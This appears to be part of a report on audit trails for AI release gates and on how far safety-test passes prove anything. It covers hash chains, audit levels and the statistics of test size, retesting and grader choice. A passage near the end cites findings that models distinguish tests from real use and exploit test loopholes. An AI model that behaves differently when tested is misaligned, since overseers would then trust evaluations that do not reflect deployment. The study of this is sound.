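A company has an obvious motive to tidy up its records after something goes wrong. Three standard tools make that harder.

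A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in a system prompt gives a completely different string. Anyone with the file can quickly recompute the hash, but the function is designed to make constructing a different file with the same hash infeasible. A company can publish the hash of a confidential document without revealing its contents, and later prove that the document hasn't changed.

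A digital signature connects a file to a person or organisation. The approver uses a private key to compute a code from the file's hash, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the approver's key signed exactly this file, but not that the approver read it.

An outside service issues a trusted timestamp by signing the file's hash together with the time. If the bank gets a timestamp for its pass marks on Monday and runs the tests on Tuesday, it can prove that the marks came first. But the bank could timestamp ten files with different pass marks and later produce the most convenient one. A log of every timestamped file would expose the other nine.

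### A three-entry hash chain

A hash chain protects both the contents and the order of the entries. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous entry's hash, so a change to the contents or order changes every hash from that point on.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 100. The first entry is the bank's failed fraud test, in which the assistant handed 188 conversations to staff. Its fingerprint is 7 × 100 + 188 = 888. The second entry is the retest, in which the assistant handed over 198. The calculation is 7 × 888 + 198 = 6,414, so the fingerprint is 414. The third entry is the decision, with 1 standing for "release".

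| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if 188 becomes 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fraud test | 188 | 888 | 897 |
| Retest | 198 | 414 | 477 |
| Decision | 1 | 899 | 340 |

If someone later changes the failing 188 to 197, one above the pass mark of 196, the first entry's fingerprint should become 897, but the log still has 888. Correcting that fingerprint makes the second entry's fingerprint wrong, and correcting the second makes the third wrong. The forger can recompute all three to get a consistent chain, but it will end in 340 instead of 899, so anyone who already holds the original final fingerprint can detect the change. The bank therefore has to give its latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a timestamping service.

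Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a working version of this, using SHA-256, by tampering with logs 2,000 times, with 500 trials each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries. The software detected every change. Nakrani points out that this follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly confirm that the program works as designed. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, and checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. But Nakrani leaves keeping an outside copy of the last fingerprint to future work, and without that copy, whoever controls the storage can rewrite the whole chain.

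Checking the chain also won't detect entries cut off the end, since the first two entries in the table form a valid chain by themselves. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, stores the chain's length and last hash in a separate file to catch this. But the file is on the same machine, so it can't replace a copy held elsewhere.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash covers the entire log. With a few of these hashes, an outsider can confirm that no old entries were removed or changed as the log grew. The design also has the computer's processor sign a statement of which model, prompt and marking scheme it loaded. An outsider could then check that a grant agency used the approved model without seeing it.

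None of these methods would detect a test that nobody logged. Suppose the bank's engineers ran the revised prompt through the fraud test three times, got scores of 193, 195 and 198, and logged only the last. The chain would contain the same three entries and the same fingerprints, ending in 899, and every check would succeed. Nakrani states that the design assumes people record events honestly.

The bank could reduce this risk by having the test software log each run when it starts, before anyone knows the score. An abandoned run would then leave an entry with no result. An auditor could also compare the log with the model vendor's bills, because two extra runs of 200 conversations would show up in the usage figures.

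### Why an exact rerun fails

Most language models won't give the same answers when an auditor reruns the tests, which is the natural first check. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Setting temperature to zero removes the random draw, but small rounding differences between computers can still change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and one different word can change the rest of an answer. Systems that search a document collection vary more, since they may retrieve different passages for the same question.

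Paul and Nandy's advisory chatbot ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the operators didn't log this setting for each request. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and the audit trail wouldn't help explain the difference. Paul and Nandy propose logging the context behind each answer, along with the hash of the document collection and the version of the software that searches it.

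An auditor with a good record can still reproduce a lot. The stored outputs don't change, so the auditor can grade them again, by hand or with a different grader, and see whether the score is still 198. The auditor can also apply the pass marks and the decision rule to that score and check that the recorded decision follows. Rerunning the tests is useful too, if the auditor compares rates instead of individual answers. A new run of the bank's fraud test might give 196 or 199, and neither would cast doubt on the record. A result of 170 would suggest that the record was false, the test conditions were different, or the vendor had changed the model. The size of gap that should cause concern depends on the number of test cases.

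### Prototypes

Paul and Nandy's own system goes furthest towards automating the record. It turns Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which contain the technical requirements for high-risk systems, into 43 checks that software can run before release, at release and during use. Each check gives a pass or a fail, and the system files the evidence under the relevant article. They wrote it for the August 2026 deadline, which the EU has since postponed.

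The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness but gives no number. Paul and Nandy make the company declare three numbers, which an assessor can see and challenge: the score it claimed in its technical documentation, the largest drop from that score it will tolerate, and a floor taken from a published benchmark or standard. The pass mark is the claimed score minus the tolerated drop, or the floor, whichever is higher. A company that claims its system resists 95% of attacks, tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and has a floor of 90% would need to reach 92%.

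Paul and Nandy tried the system on two products and compared it with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The manual audit of one product, an advisory chatbot, found eight problems in 72 hours. The software found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures. On the other product, a tool that writes marketing copy, both methods found the same four problems. The results suggest that companies could audit in less time, but two products are a small sample, and the comparison can't reveal problems that both methods missed.

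People can also read a declared threshold in different ways. The chatbot's operators failed one check because they reviewed only 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, which was far too few, according to the check, to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. They would need 59 reviews a day if this means seeing at least one bad answer when one in 20 is bad, but about 370 if it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points. So the record should contain the formula as well as the number.

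*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* focuses on the gate decision. Its "triple-gate" design checks measured performance, legal and procedural requirements, and carbon and water use at separate gates in each stage of development. The development software sends its measurements to a gate and gets back a signed decision to pass, block or throttle. The decision includes the rule behind each reason, the hashes of the evidence files and an audit number, so an outsider could trace a blocked release to a particular rule. The paper reports no quantitative results, and its plan for measuring false passes and false blocks hadn't been carried out when it was published.

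*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes using the audit record to decide whether to license an AI system. Its scheme scores each use of the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system can't be approved if any required evidence is missing. If the evidence is complete and every score is high enough, the system gets a signed certificate with an expiry date. Hospitals and insurers could look up the certificate, and the issuer could revoke it after a serious incident.

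The proposal reports no implementation or test, and its formula needs correcting. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but approves systems that score above the threshold, so more dangerous systems would pass more easily. It also claims that mismatched hashes would expose fake audits, but they would expose only reports that someone altered later, because a report fabricated from the start has a valid hash.

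Software is less useful for answering questions such as whether anyone needed the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* offers outside assessors an interview guide, a grid for grading both the development process and its results, and a report template. One of the four overall grades is for cases where the assessors didn't get enough access to judge.

The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool, which the company had already retired, and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed 11 people involved in the two projects. The company had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. The housing project had gone through three teams, and one interviewee found it hard to answer questions about work done long before,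 which would have been easier with a record made at the time.

The researchers also showed the method to six experts, who were mostly positive, although one couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. The researchers call their evidence exploratory. They didn't measure how well either system performed, so the trial can't show that assurance improves AI systems.

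### What auditors do with the record

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest checks that such a team could make. Several apply directly to release gates:

- look for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed a release
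- look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent
- compare release decisions with the company's own numerical limits
- confirm that the weights in use are the ones that went through safety testing
- check that fixes deal with the cause of a failure, and not just the prompts that revealed it

The first check is useful but easy to misread. A framework that has never stopped a release may be lenient or may have had nothing to stop, and the same is true of the four tests in Maiorano's gate that never changed an outcome. An auditor could help tell these explanations apart by submitting a version with a known fault and seeing whether the gate blocks it.

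An objector may have been wrong, so releasing a system despite an objection isn't necessarily a mistake. Auditors need to find out whether whoever approved the release saw the objection and had an answer to it. Staff may stop putting objections in writing if they know auditors will read them, so auditors need to interview people as well as read files.

Internal auditors can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may doubt that they judge their own company impartially. They also struggle to keep up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at about 110 days, so a company could release three models between one annual audit and the next. They suggest annual audits for things that change slowly, such as who has authority to make decisions, and automated checks for things that change quickly.

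*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for outside audits, so that readers can tell how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Access to the model through an interface; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
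| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of test logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

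At level 1, auditors largely trust what the company tells them. Level 2 is the first level at which they could properly check a release gate. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, read its release checklists and escalation logs, and ask staff how decisions are really made. They also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the model they tested and the model in use to confirm that they are the same. In the paper's example of a level 2 conclusion, auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

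These methods could catch a company that logged only its best test results, if the auditors happened to sample the right tests. At level 2, a determined company could probably still hide a whole series of tests. In January 2026 the paper judged level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and judged that levels 3 and 4 needed more research. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

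An audit that takes months and costs a million dollars can't precede every prompt change, so for most releases outsiders would have to rely on an auditor's check of a sample of past decisions.

### Records and safety

This evidence can show that a company followed its procedure, but the procedure itself might be a bad one. Gomez and colleagues give two examples of good paperwork alongside bad practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Boeing had documented procedures for its 737 MAX aircraft, but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

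These cases are a good reason not to trust documents alone, but auditors can find such failures by comparing the documents with what people do, as the audits of Boeing did. A company that follows its procedure faithfully but tests for the wrong thing is harder to deal with. The marketing tool in Paul and Nandy's study had a safety filter that blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text. When they tried 150 prompts designed to produce claims that were technically true but deceptive, the filter let through 34%. A gate that tested only for openly harmful text could have given this tool an impeccable record. Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence", because a pass covers only the criteria that someone thought to include.

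A complete record can help people find out why a gate failed, but it doesn't show that a system is safe. Suppose a customer of the bank reports fraud, gets password tips from the assistant and loses money. Without a good record, the bank would know only that the assistant had failed. An investigator who has one can tell which of the four links between a gate and less harm broke. The bank can then decide whether to close the loophole that let the version skip the gate, add test cases, change who approves releases or repair the prompt again.

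Records can also help provide direct evidence about harm. In a second invented example from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system uses an AI assistant to draft doctors' notes and notices a cluster of patients whose follow-up care came late. If the trail shows which version of the assistant drafted each note, reviewers can compare delays before and after each update, and between visits with and without the assistant. They would still need to know how ill the patients were, since doctors might use the assistant mostly for complicated cases, and how much the doctors edited the drafts.

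## How much a passed test proves and how consistently a gate decides

The bank's gate record shows 300 attempts to extract another customer's data and no leaks. Even if the record is complete and accurate, the assistant could still leak data once in every 200 attempts on average. An assistant with that leak rate would get through 300 attempts without a leak about 22% of the time.

By the rule of three, if a test has n independent trials and no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A system that fails with probability p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the bank, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If fraudsters make 10,000 similar attempts in a year, the clean result is compatible with anything from no leaks to about 100.

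### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities: the model is unsafe and fails at a rate p₁, or it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose the bank would call a leak rate of 1% unsafe and 0.5% acceptable. Its 300 clean attempts give a Λ of 0.22, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of an unsafe assistant at about 18%. A clean run is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000, a clean run on AdvBench gives a Λ of 0.77, which lowers a 50% chance that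 the model is unsafe to about 44%.

Solving for n shows how many prompts a developer needs to reach a chosen ratio τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many prompts. The table gives Kaur's results. In the rows about odds, an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| What a clean result should achieve | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
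|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of a false pass below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur compared these numbers with the sizes of eight widely used test sets. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to detect harms that occur at rates near 1 in 100. The largest has 2,100, far too few to detect rates near 1 in 10,000. An unsafe model with that lower rate would complete AdvBench without a failure 95% of the time. The comparison considers only the size of each set, and two of the eight don't measure harmful answers. One checks whether models refuse safe requests, and the other is a multiple-choice exam.

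A test with 30,000 prompts is expensive but possible. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019), which describes an early system for testing successive versions of a model, estimates that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day at two seconds each. Judging whether a chemistry answer would help a poisoner takes longer than two seconds, and someone also has to write 30,000 prompts that aren't variations on one another. Kaur calculates that if a test is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result couldn't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000, so developers would need other kinds of evidence for those harms.

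The zero-failure rule behind the false-pass row also blocks many acceptable models. With 299 prompts, the gate would stop a model that fails 0.5% of the time in 78% of tests. If a 1% failure rate is unsafe and 0.5% is acceptable, a developer who wants to keep both false passes and false blocks near 5% needs about 3,140 prompts and should let a model pass with up to 22 failures. Kaur points out that, for common harms, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure, but the two results can both point the same way. With 520 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times, so a single failure is also evidence that the true rate is lower. A zero-failure pass mark makes more sense when even one failure is intolerable.

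### The cost of an unsafe release

How much evidence is enough depends on what the mistakes cost. Kaur's rule is to release when the expected cost of an unsafe release is no greater than the expected cost of an unnecessary delay. This gives

τ = 1 / (L × O)

where L is the cost of an unsafe release divided by the cost of a delay, and O is the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01. The last row of the table shows the price: 915 clean prompts for a harm at 1 in 100, and over 92,000 for one at 1 in 10,000. The bank's 300 attempts would justify release from even odds only if a leaking assistant cost no more than about 4.5 times as much as a delay.

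The starting odds that a model is unsafe matter as much as the relative harm of an unsafe release and a delay, and they are easier to manipulate. If an unsafe release is ten times worse than a delay, a developer who assumes even odds needs 458 clean prompts at the 1% rate, but one who argues that the model had only a 10% chance of being unsafe before testing needs 21. The formula makes risk tolerance explicit, but it protects no one unless somebody other than the product team agrees to both values before the test.

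### Related prompts and repeated answers

All these figures assume independent trials. In practice, test writers often take one idea and reword it many times, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others too. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are. If the bank's 300 attempts were 12 tricks in 25 wordings each, with ρ at 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The 300 prompts would be worth about 88 independent ones, and the rule of three would allow a leak rate of up to 3.4%, not 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

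*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Evan Miller's 2024 finding that the standard error can more than triple once it accounts for repeated answers to the same question. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a threefold increase means the test provides only a ninth of the information it seemed to.

Repeated answers are still useful for finding prompts that fail only occasionally. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict over 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested small open models on 5,694 prompts. For one model, five answers per prompt exposed 771 prompts that could produce a failure and 150 answers exposed 1,554, but the overall share of bad answers barely changed. Adding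 new prompts is therefore more useful than repeating old ones when a gate limits the average failure rate. If the gate is meant to stop a determined attacker, testers should repeat prompts, because the attacker can keep asking until the model fails.

Developers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported problems on four of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each. That supports a per-prompt failure rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. Readers can't work out the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, from the published numbers.

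### More informative tests

Passing a test is stronger evidence of safety when unsafe models are much less likely to pass than acceptable ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If unsafe models produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a fixed test set, without a failure, to lower the odds as much. If a second team could get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but also from 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns by that team would be weaker evidence of safety than one by the first team.

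Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but they show why a good test needs more than a high attack success rate. To measure how often a team succeeds against unsafe models, developers need to test the team on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Success against acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone has to establish that those models are acceptable. A campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers send a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

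*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare failures occur using far fewer samples. The method alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collects harmful answers from it, and weights each one by how likely the original model would have been to write it. With 500 samples, it could estimate a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000 for a given question, while ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers to get one harmful answer on average.

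This method avoids part of Kaur's limit, but it estimates the risk of only one question at a time. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question in ways that looked harmless could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. The method also needs the model's internals, which only the bank's vendor can access.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk from questions nobody had tested. They measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest. They used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts could help a developer decide where to test more, but the margin is wide for a pass mark, because the true risk might be 1 in 1,000 when the forecast is 1 in 10,000.

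### A reporting template

Kaur proposes a form for developers to fill in for each type of harm. They would report the number of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, how many answers each prompt received, and how closely results from related prompts agree. They would also give the upper limit on the failure rate, the evidence threshold with the consequences and odds used to set it, and the test's success rates on unsafe and acceptable models. Finally, they would state how closely the prompts resemble real use, what claim the result supports, and whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test.

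Most of this would fit easily into a gate record. Kaur says that developers already have the necessary data, but that seems optimistic for the two success rates. The form would still be useful with gaps, because a reader who sees "unknown" beside those rates knows that nobody can say how much the clean result proves.

### The chance of passing

Plotting a system's chance of passing against its true success rate shows how predictable a gate is. Quality engineers call this graph an operating characteristic curve. With a perfect gate, the chance of passing would jump from zero to 100% at the pass mark. Real tests use samples, so the chance rises gradually in an S-shaped curve, which becomes steeper with more trials.

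For example, the Chinese standard that CSET translated sets a 90% pass mark for chatbots and requires a sample of at least 1,000 answers. The table shows the chance that a sample of 1,000 independent answers meets that mark.

| True share of acceptable answers | Passes on one try | Passes at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 8% |
| 89% | 17% | 43% |
| 90% | 53% | 89% |
| 91% | 88% | over 99% |
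| 92% | 99% | over 99% |

The test reliably distinguishes a service at 88% from one at 92%, but a service at 89% wrongly passes about one time in six, and one exactly at the pass mark passes only slightly more than half the time. A service must pass both the human check and the software check. A service at 89% would pass both about 3% of the time if the two results were unrelated, and 17% of the time if both checks covered the same answers and always agreed.

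The "true share" can mean accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population of similar questions, a distinction made in *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppose a Chinese provider has a bank of 2,000 questions, and its model always answers the same 1,780 of them (89%) acceptably. Drawing 1,000 questions from that bank gives a false pass about 9% of the time, rather than 17%, because the sample covers half the bank. The 17% figure applies to the wider population, which is closer to what users will ask.

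### Retesting until a pass

Allowing three tries instead of one raises the chance of a false pass at 89% from 17% to 43%, even though the service hasn't changed. This can happen without the provider hiding anything, because an engineer may sincerely believe that a narrow failure was bad luck and run the test again.

A gate can allow retests safely if it counts all the results. If the provider commits in advance to three samples and needs 2,700 acceptable answers out of 3,000, a service at 89% passes only about 4% of the time. A service at 91% passes about 97% of the time, so the extra testing also helps good services. Fixing the number of samples matters because a provider that stops as soon as the running total looks good gets extra chances to pass by luck. Pollanen (2026) gives the same warning in *The Price of Correlated Tests* about repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound as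 data accumulate.

Retesting is different when engineers have changed the system, as the bank's engineers did after the first fraud test. The bank drew new conversations for its retest, but some developers will want to reuse a test set. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) explains that H versions can share one test set if developers learn nothing from the results and the permitted false-pass risk is divided by H. For 32 versions and a total risk of 5%, a zero-failure test at the 1% rate would need 643 prompts instead of 299. If developers do see the results, the simplest safe option is a fresh set of 643 prompts for each version, about 20,600 in all. Showing developers only "pass" or "fail" reduces that number because it gives them less to tune against, but it also makes failures harder to fix. The *ease.ml/ci* system alerts users when they have used a test set too many times.

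### Many tests at once

Each blocking test added to a gate is another chance to stop a sound release by mistake. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a sound release, the chance of passing them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the gate stops a sound release about 64% of the time. For the gate to stop only 5% of sound releases, each test could wrongly stop only about 0.26% of them. With the same 5% error in each test, the bank's three tests would block about 14% of sound releases.

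Real tests are rarely independent. Pollanen modelled 20 tests that each wrongly fail 5% of good models and pass 30% of flawed ones. When the tests were independent, 35.8% of good models passed all 20. When the tests tended to make the same mistakes (a correlation of 0.3), 55.5% did, but flawed models that passed one test were also more likely to pass the others. In a pool with 100 flawed models for every good one, nearly all the models that passed 20 independent tests were good, compared with 86% when the tests were correlated.

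Adding more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to fix this. For 99% of approved models to be good, Pollanen's gate needed 8 tests if they were independent, 74 if their correlation was 0.3, and 5,182 if it was 0.5. The largest set would reject more than nine in ten good models. The pool in this example resembles the many intermediate versions that a training run produces, and most companies' release candidates should be better than that. But guessing the correlation is risky more generally. In another example, with 490 flawed candidates and 12 tests, the expected number of false passes rose from 0.4 to 4.3 when the true correlation was 0.4 instead of the 0.2 the team had assumed.

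Alternatively, a gate could require a model to pass most of the tests instead of all of them. Pollanen found that with 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes approved almost every good model, and more than 99% of the approved models were good. This works only when the tests are different measurements of the same quality. The bank's privacy test measures a different quality, so it must remain compulsory.

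### Margins and inconclusive results

A single pass mark leaves no room for sampling error. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, advises American military testers to choose two performance levels, one that should pass and a worse one that should fail. If a system should pass at 90% and fail at 80%, with a 10% risk of error on each side, the tester needs 86 trials and allows up to 12 failures. Without a gap between the levels, the two risks add up to 100%, because passing a system exactly at the mark counts as one error and failing it counts as the other. If the tester demands strong proof from a small test, good suppliers will often fail. In Truett's example, a system that succeeds 95% of the time, against a requirement of 90%, passes a 50-trial test only 54% of the time when the limit is two failures.

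China's test could have a margin too. Requiring 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000, instead of 900, would cut the chance that a service with exactly 90% acceptable answers passes from 53% to about 5%. But a service at 92% would then pass only about 70% of the time. Reducing the chances of passing the first service and failing the second to 5% each would take about 2,200 answers.

Another approach is to allow an inconclusive result. *AgentAssay* calculates a confidence interval for the true success rate. The system passes if the whole interval is at or above the pass mark and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With 95% intervals and the Chinese mark, 919 or more acceptable answers would be a pass, 881 or fewer would be a failure, and anything in between would be inconclusive. The bank's first fraud result, 188 out of 200, would clearly fail the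 98% mark. Its successful retest, 198 out of 200, would be inconclusive, and only a perfect score would pass. This is less strict than it sounds, because an assistant that really hands over only 97% of fraud reports would still reach the 98% mark, 196 out of 200, about 28% of the time.

Maiorano's gate sends a version to human review only when its score falls in a range below the pass mark, so no one reviews a version that barely passes. The width of that range stays the same however many tests are run.

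*AGO AI Quality Gate* simulates comparisons between each new version of a system and its predecessor on 20 to 200 test cases. A simple rule approved any version whose observed score was no more than 3 percentage points below the old one. When the new version was actually 5 points worse, this rule approved it 42% of the time with 20 test cases and 29% with 200. A stricter rule estimated the probability of a real decline and sent doubtful decisions to people, which creates work for reviewers. It reduced the approval rates to 33% and 22%.

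The stricter rule also stopped or sent for review 49% of the versions that hadn't changed in quality when the test had 20 cases, and 24% when it had 200. Even with 200 cases, the gate still approved about one in five of the worse versions. The approach helps, but a company that wants consistent decisions about small changes needs much larger tests.

### Test inputs and real use

However large the test, a clean result limits the failure rate only for inputs like those tested. It sets no limit for other inputs unless someone can show that the two kinds are related. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. On a measure of text similarity, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. A low failure rate on these sets is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary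 use. This doesn't make them bad tests, since their designers wanted prompts like those of attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison.

Developers who know how customers use a system can correct for an unrepresentative mix of test questions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes dividing situations into classes, estimating how often each will occur, and weighting the test results to match. Suppose half of the account questions in the bank's test are about fees and half are about disputed charges, and the assistant gets 98% of the fee questions and 92% of the disputed-charge questions right. Its score is 95%, exactly the pass mark. If four in five of customers' account questions are about disputed charges, the weighted score is 93.2%, and the version should fail.

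Weighting can't help with a class of question that the test leaves out, or with a model that behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Attackers are also a problem because they choose the questions most likely to work, and the mix of questions will change as soon as one of them finds a weakness and tells others.

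## Experiments on whether test results predict behaviour after release

Even if the bank weights its test questions to match what customers ask and uses thousands of them, it can rely on a pass only if the assistant behaves with customers as it did in the test. Researchers call the difference between behaviour in testing and in real use the evaluation gap. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

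In some experiments, researchers keep the model fixed and vary the test to see how much the score changes. In others, they forecast how often a model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with the model's behaviour in real use. The second method gives more direct evidence, but it requires access to users' conversations, which companies rarely share.

### The software around the model

Many products wrap the model in a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, check its own work or split a task into parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested whether scores from bare models still hold once a scaffold is added. The main experiment, registered publicly in advance, ran six leading models from February 2026 on four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to think) and refusals (declining harmful requests but not harmless ones).

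Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model reason in steps with simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies ("workers") and combined their answers. The experiment scored 60,112 answers in total. Of the direct answers, 75.9% were safe. The step-by-step and critic scaffolds each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that the study had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

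The likely cause is that map-reduce lost part of the question. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the workers almost never received the answer options. They answered as if the question were open-ended, and the final step had to match their answers to options the workers hadn't seen. On the truthfulness benchmark, correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Some of this fall may be specific to multiple-choice exams, since a bank's customers don't write answer options. But a scaffold that drops answer options could also drop a customer's remark that she didn't recognise a payment, and a test of the model without the scaffold wouldn't catch that.

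The map-reduce scaffold made almost no difference to sycophancy on average, but its effect varied widely between models. On the same questions, the share of safe answers fell by 16.8 points for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4. A developer therefore can't correct a bare model's score by subtracting a scaffold's average effect.

The study may be biased because its author built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding that model from the results reduces the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. The scaffolds were simple versions, so the figures don't describe any commercial product.

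A smaller experiment compared how five models answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers on four of its five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

With a pass mark of 95%, the average model would fail the bias test in one format and pass it in the other. The study is best known for these shifts of roughly 5 to 20 points, but they may reflect differences in scoring as well as format, because software picked out the multiple-choice answers while an AI model judged the open-ended ones. This experiment wasn't preregistered, although its design was final before data collection began.

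The study also argues against basing release decisions on one combined safety score. It estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so these data can't show whether the score is worthless or highly reliable.

### The choice of grader

The scoring method can matter even when the answers stay the same. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the prompts of five benchmarks of harmful requests from their scoring methods. They then tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five methods scored that answer.

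The prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how far the results can diverge:

| Scoring method | What it looks for | Answers it rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that breaks a stated policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

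If a gate allowed at most 30% unsafe answers, these results would pass under two of the methods and fail under the other three. None of the methods is obviously wrong, but they define "unsafe" differently, and a reader who sees only the final percentage wouldn't know that.

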